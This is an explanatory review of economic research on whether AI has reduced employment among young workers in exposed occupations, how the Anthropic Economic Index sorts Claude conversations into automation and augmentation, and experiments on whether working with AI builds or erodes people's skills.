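Employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or fewer join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and that this is at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring has fallen everywhere, but after 2022 a gap opened between firms' hiring rates for young people in more exposed and less exposed jobs.

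A fall in graduate hiring would explain why layoff figures look so low. A firm that stops recruiting graduates doesn't lay anyone off, and the people it would have hired never appear in its records.

A moderate fall in hiring can produce a gap of this size, because people leave the 22-to-25 age band quickly. If everyone joined an occupation at 22 and stayed, new recruits would replace the whole band every four years. On that assumption, a lasting cut of about 21% in hiring from November 2022 would have reduced employment in the band by 19% after three years and seven months.

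### Software developers and customer service staff

Software developers and customer service representatives are the study's best-known examples. Both occupations are in the group most exposed to AI, and the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially in both.

Developers are the harder case to interpret, because technology companies had several reasons besides AI to hire fewer people. They had recruited heavily during the pandemic, and from 2022 a change in US tax law stopped them from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the steep decline in young developers' employment had various causes.

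But the pattern extends beyond developers. Employment of young workers grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 19.0 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, and 16.6 points when they left out technology firms.

Young developers' average base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Young developers may have been in demand, or firms may have cut hiring mainly among the lowest-paid beginners, which would also raise the average.

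Customer service staff may be at greater risk than developers in the long run, because a company doesn't want more complaints even if they cost less to answer.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate rises are the most plausible reason for young workers' difficulties. Online job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in industries sensitive to interest rates (information, finance, and professional and technical services), compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the cause.

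Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that the decline came too early for AI to explain it. Almost half of the fall among young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with privacy assurances for companies until that August, and at the end of 2023 fewer than 6% of large firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. It seems unlikely that employers had already handed much junior work to AI. But some managers may have held back on hiring before their firms adopted AI because they expected it to do the work soon.

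Even the concentration of losses among young workers could be the result of a general hiring freeze rather than a collapse in junior jobs. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 age band shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Each older band stays the same size because it gains as many people from the band below as it loses at the top. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since 2022.

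Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap, using other economists' estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rate changes. Adjusting for these estimates made almost no difference. In a smaller sample going back to 2018, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 17.9 points without the adjustment and 17.8 with it. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

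Both sides cite a 2020 study of interest rates by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that it found larger effects on workers whose tasks are easy to automate, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its estimates to show that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive to interest rates. Both can be right if the tasks that older machines could easily automate, many of them in factories, differ from those exposed to generative AI. But the study's estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't separate young workers from old, so they could easily miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on graduate hiring at software companies.

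The reply on ageing is more convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap both among people aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree. In these groups, the ages at which people start work differ less between exposed and less exposed occupations, so a general hiring freeze should affect the two kinds of occupation about equally.

### How the authors changed their estimates

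The February 2026 reply concedes part of the argument about timing. It compares different jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that company-wide staff cuts don't count as evidence about AI. Measured this way, the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The reply accepts that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

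The within-firm estimates have since become less certain. One of these, a 16% decline, was the main result in the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). For the August 2026 revision, they improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the original paper's rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5%, compared with 11% in August 2025, and could be due to chance. The estimate for the next fifth is 12%, compared with 10%. With looser rules, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant.

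The main result is now the 19% gap, which is simpler to calculate but doesn't account for what else was happening at each firm. The rise from 15% to 19% on this measure is evidence that the gap widened. The earlier headline figure of 16% came from a different measure, so comparing it with 19% doesn't show whether the gap changed.

### Education and the pandemic

Controlling for education weakens the results more than controlling for interest rates does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. In their larger sample of firms, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

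The right figure depends on why occupations with many graduates are doing badly. Students whose schooling suffered in the pandemic may be less prepared for these jobs, in which case the lower figure is better because it removes a cause unrelated to AI. But AI may also be especially good at the formal, written knowledge that people learn at university. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the higher figure is better. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because almost no graduate jobs have little exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

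Poor schooling can't fully explain the pattern, however. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This gap appears among workers up to age 30.

The two groups of occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT existed. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, probably because many office workers could keep working from home. This relative measure has since fallen about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 level by about November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points further. If exposed occupations were only returning to normal after the pandemic, the decline should have stopped in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that a longer-lasting change is more likely, and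 name AI, remote work and disrupted education as possible causes.

### Whether government data show the same gap

The ADP payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and its total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed fifth was 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll records. The gap was 2.2 points in the survey, with a plausible range that includes zero.

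The two sources agree well on office-based industries (professional, information and financial services), where the difference is 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs fell 7 points behind in the payroll records but moved 25 points ahead in the survey. Some of this may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers to match the population. Without the weights, the overall difference in the survey is 4.7 points, still only about a third of the payroll figure. The gap is probably real in the industries that use AI most, but 19% is too high for the country as a whole.

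Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, tested this separately with government records that link workers to their employers. These records don't include occupations, so he compared industries in each state by how exposed their jobs were to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

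Tucker attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025 to interest rates, but finds no sign that rates explain the rapid fall in hiring. AI doesn't easily explain such a rapid fall either, since hiring began falling immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have been using it much. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of these trends may have begun before the release.

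### New graduates

People who never get a job in an exposed occupation don't appear in payroll data for that occupation. Researchers can find out what happens to them by grouping people by what they studied. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each subject's exposure as the average exposure of the occupations its recent graduates used to enter. If most graduates in a subject became programmers, for example, a graduate in that subject who now works in a shop still counts as highly exposed. Because the measure uses earlier graduates' jobs, AI's effect on later hiring can't change which subjects count as exposed.

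One study found that employment among new graduates from the most exposed subjects was initially 5 percentage points lower, and earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any effect on pay, but they tracked pay within occupations. If a bank hires fewer analysts at the usual salary, analysts' pay stays the same, but the graduates it turns away may earn much less elsewhere.

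This is some of the best evidence that young people themselves have lost out, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Computing graduates, for instance, would have suffered from the slump in technology hiring even without AI. The evidence also isn't fully independent of the earlier evidence, because Tucker worked on both government studies.

Other researchers disagree about whether AI has weakened the job market for graduates in general. Smith's (2026) analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute accepts that graduates are in more exposed occupations but doesn't think exposure is behind their weak job market. It notes that young graduates were more likely in 2017 than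 they are now to be in jobs that don't need a degree. That makes it doubtful that AI has pushed graduates as a whole into worse jobs, though a shift among those from a few exposed subjects could be too small to affect the average.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when AI use at work might for the first time have been widespread enough to affect a whole graduating class. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is usually almost 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

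Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

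The result is good evidence against a sudden crisis, but a survey of this kind could miss a moderate rise in unemployment. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 6% were unemployed, the estimate for one summer would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the change between two summers would have a margin of about 2 points.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things:

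| Study | Young people studied | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22–25, in more exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Aged 22–24, in the most exposed industries in each state | Employment down 12% in ten quarters |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates from the most exposed subjects | Employment 5 points lower and earnings 13% lower at first |
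| Fairlie and Wu | All recent graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 |

Employment in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising, for example if a graduate who hoped to be a financial analyst works in a café instead. Fairlie and Wu's result therefore doesn't contradict a fall in hiring for exposed jobs, but it limits how we can interpret the 19%. In the payroll sample, 57% of young workers started in the more exposed occupations. If these occupations had grown by 10% like the others, total young employment would have grown by 10% too. Instead it fell by about 2%, which leaves it 11% short (0.98 ÷ 1.10 = 0.89). If the same were true nationwide and all the missing workers were looking for work, youth unemployment would have risen by about 11 percentage points. That can't have happened, because the rate for all workers aged 22 to 27 was only 7.4%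 in the New York Fed figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite. Either many of the missing workers found jobs at other firms or stopped looking, or the 10% growth in less exposed occupations wasn't a realistic benchmark.

Researchers can also get opposite results from the same method if they use different data. Remote work might put employers off hiring beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define junior workers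 by age, while Lambert and Schindler use job seniority, which may explain part of the difference. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home.

The US studies of young workers compare groups of occupations, but they have no data on what would have happened to the same people without AI. A gap between two groups can show that young people have been getting fewer of certain jobs, and roughly when that began. It can't show how much of the change AI caused, because the groups also differ in education, industry and much else. Adjusting for these differences helps only if researchers can measure them well and AI doesn't affect jobs through them.

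Knowing which employers use AI would provide better evidence, but ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The decline was smallest in the states where people use it least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the states with heavy use may also have many technology companies, which had other reasons to hire less. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would avoid some of this problem. Even then, a firm might adopt AI because it already planned to shrink, or because it was growing and had money to spend.

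## Do jobs fare better where AI assists than where it takes over?

An exposure score doesn't distinguish between a paralegal who hands a contract to a chatbot and one who works through the contract with the chatbot's help. If collaborating with AI protects jobs and delegating to it threatens them, employment should have held up better in occupations where people mostly collaborate. Testing this requires data on how people use AI as well as how much, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues took from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets about what people do with Claude.

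### How the Index sorts conversations

Recent reports each draw on about a million chat conversations, and a Claude model does the sorting. It matches each conversation to one of the work tasks in O*NET and assigns it to one of five types, which Anthropic (2026) groups into automation and augmentation:

| Type | What happens | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" | Automation |
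| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and comments on the result | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude develop something together | A manager and Claude rework a job advertisement line by line | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | A shop owner asks how sales tax works | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | An analyst asks whether her formula is right | Augmentation |

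Both examples of automation come from Anthropic. A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from task iteration because both involve several rounds. If the person with the email had also rewritten a sentence or two, the conversation might have counted as augmentation.

An occupation's automation ratio is the share of its conversations that fall into the first two types, and its augmentation ratio is the share in the other three. Some conversations fit none of the five, so the two ratios don't add up to 100%. The remainder is 3% or 4% in chat as a whole, but it can be much larger in occupations with little AI use.

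### How the shares have changed

The first report, in early 2025, put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later reports give 56% and 41% for the same period, probably because they also count conversations that fit neither category.

Since August 2025 the Index has also covered Anthropic's programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to Claude without anyone typing into a chat window. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of this business use was automation. That isn't surprising, because tasks such as sorting incoming invoices don't require a back-and-forth conversation.

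| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Business use: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not covered |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | at most 47% | sharply lower |

Most of the change in chat came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025 and fell back to 32% by November. In August, for the first time, people handed tasks over more often than they collaborated, but by November collaboration was again more common. The 53% figure for February 2026 comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. Anthropic (2026) attributes the small increase to more learning and validation.

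### Why a sharp change may not be real

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the model that sorts the conversations. When Appel and colleagues re-sorted the August 2025 conversations with the previous model, they got 45% automation instead of 49%, which reduces the rise since January from 8 percentage points to 4.

Anthropic again switched to a newer sorting model for the November data, and automation fell by 4 points. Anthropic notes that such switches tend to have modest effects, but a modest effect would be enough to explain the whole fall. It also points out that augmentation rose in a broad range of occupations. That makes a change in the mix of tasks a less likely cause, but a new sorting model could also shift every occupation at once. The safest reading of the chat figures is that people have split their use fairly evenly between the two categories throughout, perhaps with a slight rise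 in automation since the start.

The drop in automated business use in February 2026 is harder to interpret. A chat conversation counts as one record however long it is, but each business record is a single request and its answer, even if it comes from the middle of a long session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one assignment into many small requests, and by February it made up a large part of this traffic. If companies delegate 80 tasks to Claude and collaborate with it on 20, with one request per task, the automation share is 80%. If new software then splits each collaborative task into five requests, those 20 tasks produce 100 records and the automation share drops to 44% (80 ÷ 180), even though nobody works differently. Splitting the delegated tasks instead would raise the share. PPC Land similarly attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

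The people and products in the sample change too. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations, partly because of school holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Earlier reports each sampled a single week, but the newest, covering spring 2026, samples continuously and combines ordinary chat with Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Adding agent sessions would probably raise the automation share even if people chatted as before, so a figure from the new series wouldn't be comparable with those in the table.

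The newest report focuses more on a related measure, autonomy, which rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is fully automated but leaves Claude little to decide, while a request for a website leaves it a lot to decide.

### Whether the type of use predicts employment

In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by each ratio, divided each ranking into fifths, and tracked employment among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell in the occupations with the highest automation ratios. It grew in the fifth with the highest augmentation ratios, and faster than in most of the other fifths.

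Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth did not improve consistently with each step up the augmentation ranking, as it should have if augmentation protected jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where they work, updates the analysis on a public dashboard with newer payroll and Index data. In July 2026, the dashboard still showed a clear relationship among young workers between a higher automation ratio and falling or slower-growing employment. It showed no clear relationship for the augmentation ratio.

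This may look contradictory, since more automation should mean less augmentation. If the ratios always added up to 100%, a clear pattern in one would have to appear in reverse in the other. They don't, because of the conversations that fit neither category. Three invented occupations show how the two results can both be right:

| Occupation | Automation ratio | Augmentation ratio | Neither | Young workers' jobs |
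|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where few people use AI | 20% | 20% | 60% | growing |
| B, where people mostly delegate | 60% | 35% | 5% | shrinking |
| C, where people mostly collaborate | 20% | 75% | 5% | growing |

The two occupations with low automation ratios are growing, and the one with a high ratio is shrinking. Augmentation ratios show no such pattern, because the shrinking occupation ranks between the two growing ones.

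The real data resemble this example. In the two fifths of occupations with the lowest augmentation ratios, the average occupation accounted for only 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, and a high share of those fitted neither category. In the other three fifths, the average was between 0.33% and 0.47%. Hardly anyone uses Claude in many low-augmentation occupations, so AI has had little chance to affect employment in them.

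Young workers' jobs seem to have held up both in occupations where people collaborate with AI and in those where they barely use it. This supports the claim that employment has been weaker where people delegate more to AI, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that collaborating with AI adds jobs or protects existing ones. Occupations used to collaborating with AI haven't generally been among those losing jobs, but an employer can't infer from these data that buying a tool designed for collaboration will protect anyone's job.

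### Whether automation is the cause

Even the clearer of the two relationships could have another explanation. People in the highest automation group delegate more to Claude, but they also use it far more. The average occupation in that group accounted for 0.73% of Claude conversations, about fifteen times the 0.05% in the lowest group. The decline in the highest group may therefore partly repeat the finding that young workers have lost ground in occupations with high exposure to AI, whatever the type of use.

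Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the occupations with little Claude use and got similar results for both ratios. This is evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on those occupations. But the remaining ones could still differ widely in how much their tasks involve AI. A better test would compare occupations with equal amounts of use but different automation ratios.

In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a reasonable argument that AI caused the declines in employment. The declines are concentrated where people use Claude for automation, and they mostly affect the young. Higher interest rates, remote work or disrupted schooling wouldn't obviously produce that combination. But automation is closely tied to total use, which weakens the argument. Software development accounts for a large share of Claude conversations, and technology companies had several other reasons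 to hire fewer beginners.

The timing of the measurements is another difficulty. For its main results, the revision sorts occupations using the March 2025 release of the Index, then compares their employment from November 2022 to June 2026. It therefore classifies hiring in 2023 by how people worked with much better tools two years later. The revision also repeats the analysis with pooled data from three later releases, which are closer to recent use but further from the period when the decline began.

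The March 2025 release also leaves out business use through the API, because it covers only the chat product. If a company's software answers billing questions through the API with no employee involved, customer service representatives lose tasks that don't appear in the chat data. A representative who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult reply does appear, and counts as augmentation. The omission matters because people delegate most in business use. For the later releases, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine chat and business use.

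They have also stopped calling their own results "augmentation", because growth economists use "labour-augmenting" for technology that in effect multiplies the amount of labour. They now write "complementary usage", and report that employment is flat or rising where such usage dominates, especially among experienced workers.

The new term implies more than the conversations can show. In economics, AI complements workers if better or cheaper AI makes employers want more of them. The Index instead records whether people and Claude worked on something together. An insurer's staff who edit AI-drafted letters are collaborating with AI, even if the insurer then needs fewer staff.

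### Whose conversations they are

The Index sorts conversations by what they are about and can't reliably identify the user's job. In November 2025, only 46% of chat conversations were for work. The rest were coursework or personal, but the Index may still match a student's question about a balance sheet to one of an accountant's tasks.

This can reverse the meaning of the augmentation ratio. Suppose someone who used to pay a tax preparer asks Claude to explain the form, then fills it in alone. The conversation counts as learning, and so as augmentation, yet the tax preparer has lost a client. If many conversations about an occupation's tasks come from its former customers, a high augmentation ratio could be a sign that the occupation is losing work.

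Claude's users also differ from the American workers whose payroll records the study uses. The United States accounted for 21.6% of chat use in August 2025, according to Appel and colleagues, and people in countries where Claude is less common delegate more to it, even on similar tasks. An occupation's automation ratio may therefore partly reflect how people work in other countries.

Anthropic linked a spring 2026 survey to the Claude use of about 9,700 respondents. Roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If women make up as small a share of all Claude users as they do of the respondents, the Index will tend to overstate delegation in occupations where most workers are women. Surveying people about both their jobs and their AI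 use would avoid much of this problem. The new survey is a start, but it covers only fairly regular Claude users who agreed to answer.

### What one conversation can show

A conversation may cover only part of a task, as when a bookkeeper pastes a chatbot's table into the ledger. The Index records what the person hands to the chatbot but not the work they do afterwards, and counts the conversation as automation.

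Delegated tasks also sometimes fail. In November 2025, Claude rated 67% of its chat conversations and 49% of its business requests as successful. The business figure may be lower partly because a single request from the middle of a session is hard to judge, and an AI's assessment of its own work is uncertain in any case. When an attempt fails, a person may have to do the task, but the task still counts as automated in the automation ratio.

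Sorting whole occupations into fifths also hides the mix of automation and augmentation within each one. A Burning Glass Institute study of job postings found that the same occupations experience both. For example, software could take over routine billing questions from a bank's customer service staff, while the staff use a chatbot to prepare for complicated complaints. The number of staff would depend on the balance between the two and on how many customers contact the bank, which neither ratio measures.

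The person who delegates a task may not be the one whose job is at risk. When a senior lawyer asks Claude to summarise case files, the conversation counts as automation. The lawyer saves time, but the junior who used to write the summaries has less to do. This would fit the age pattern in the payroll data.

Anthropic's survey may show the same division. People who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their own pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Across all respondents, 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought there was a more than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. These are expectations, and people tend to worry less about themselves than about others. People enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more from it, although the link with optimism remained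 when Anthropic accounted for how long each person had used Claude.

### Whether collaboration turns into delegation

If people collaborate with AI mainly because it can't yet do the task alone, a high augmentation ratio doesn't offer jobs lasting protection. A user who corrects a model's work five times today may not need to correct it at all once the model improves.

Coding may already be going through this change. Anthropic reports that coding tasks are moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API. Two largely automated business uses at least doubled their share in the last three months of that period. One was sales work, such as drafting emails to potential customers, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

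The chat figures can miss a shift of this kind entirely. If people take the tasks they are ready to delegate to another product, the remaining conversations may be just as collaborative as before. For example, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic found that Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the overall difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work, and the rest because they asked for different things. Part of the gap remained when the products used the same model, so a product's design seems to affect how much people delegate.

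This evidence compares different people. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may have wanted to delegate from the start, so we can't tell whether chat users would also delegate if they switched to a coding agent.

Some evidence also goes against a steady drift towards delegation. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to give a directive and 3.6 points more likely to iterate, according to PPC Land. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might delegate more, but it found the opposite. The experienced users were also more successful, by about 4 points after accounting for the task, model, country and other differences. Perhaps people learn that they get better results by staying involved. If so, collaboration could last longer than the technology's limits alone would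 suggest.

But early users may always have worked this way, and those who found Claude unhelpful have left. Experienced users who prefer to delegate may also do more of it outside chat. The comparison is more reassuring about people who choose how to use AI than about those whose employers choose for them. A company can process its invoices through the API whether or not the clerk who used to process them prefers to delegate.

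Appel and colleagues point out that how any increase in delegation affects workers depends on its cause. If delegation rises because models can do more tasks alone, the people who do those tasks are at greater risk. If it rises because users are learning to delegate well, those who adapt best may become more valuable and earn more. Both could happen in the same office, where the people who manage the AI gain and those who used to do the work lose out.

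Researchers could test whether collaboration is a passing stage by following occupations in which people mostly collaborated with AI in early 2025. If some of these have since moved towards delegation, and young workers' employment falls in them but not in the rest, a high augmentation ratio in one year would be a poor guide to jobs a few years later. The test would need a consistent measure across chat, agents and business use. Anthropic could provide one by sorting its old and new samples with the same model, as it did when it checked the August 2025 figures.

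## Do people who work with AI gain or lose skill?

People who work through a problem with AI may learn from it, or they may let it do the thinking and learn nothing. You can't tell which from their output, since the answer can be good either way. People may also perform well with a tool but poorly without it, and neither result is a measure of what employers will pay for the skill. London's taxi drivers, for example, knew the streets as well as ever after digital maps arrived, but their wages fell.

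### Customer support staff

The best evidence that AI can teach people their job comes from a large software company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. The company gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. The tool's makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

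Most staff who got the tool received it between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare how output changed among people who had the tool and people who didn't yet have it.

With the tool, staff resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth hardly improved and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New recruits with the tool were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach.

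To find out whether people had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened when the tool broke down for minutes or hours. During these breakdowns, people who were used to the tool still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The improvement was small if the breakdown came a month after they started using the tool, and larger after three months. It appeared in people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not in those who had mostly ignored them. This makes sense if people learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

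The tool rarely broke down, so these estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on the days it did. The test also measured only how long chats lasted, not whether staff solved the problem. The results are fairly good evidence that staff could still cope without the tool, but weaker evidence that they had become better at solving problems.

The tool was also primitive by today's standards. Even when it worked, it offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and staff followed only 38% of its suggestions, so they still did much of the thinking. They might get much less practice with a current model that can answer nearly every question.

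*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that the benefits varied widely. Using AI cut response times by about 12% for one fifth of the staff but raised them by about 9% for another fifth, whose customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to get back in touch within ten minutes. But these figures only measure performance with the tool, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the breakdown test with a current model.

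### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

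The programmers who'd had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Programmers with more than seven years' experience also scored lower if they'd had AI, presumably because the library was new to them too.

The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library worked.

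They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
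| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny (the 86% comes from only two people), and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. More notably, the people who kept asking AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They handed over the errors that others seem to have learned from. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so extra work doesn't help unless it involves thinking.

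The trial lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could for a flat fee. An employee who needed Trio for next month's project would have more reason to understand it. The trial also can't show whether the AI group would have caught up later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less involvement, but they haven't tested this. It might also be hard to get people to practise without AI. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

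### Students and puzzle solvers

Larger experiments have mostly found the same split between performance with AI and without it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students AI help with maths practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without it, than students who had not been given AI. A tutor program that made students work on the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores.

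In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people took a reading test that ended with three questions everyone had to answer alone. Those who'd had AI for the earlier questions solved fewer of the final three (76%, compared with 89% for those who hadn't) and skipped more. It seems likely that they had got used to help and gave up sooner, since people don't lose reading ability in one sitting.

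*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it, and that their scores with AI overestimated what they could do alone. Those who put in more effort of their own while AI was available improved more. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI improved people's results in a game but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. The people who did best with AI tended to do worse without it. But those who often explained their reasoning to the AI later outplayed people who had never had it.

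*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) is more encouraging. People kept some of their gains from AI after they lost access to it, and the experiment found no sign of harm. But the follow-up came immediately and didn't test the same skills on a new task, so it doesn't show that people had learned anything lasting.

### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

People may also lose skills they already have. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI.

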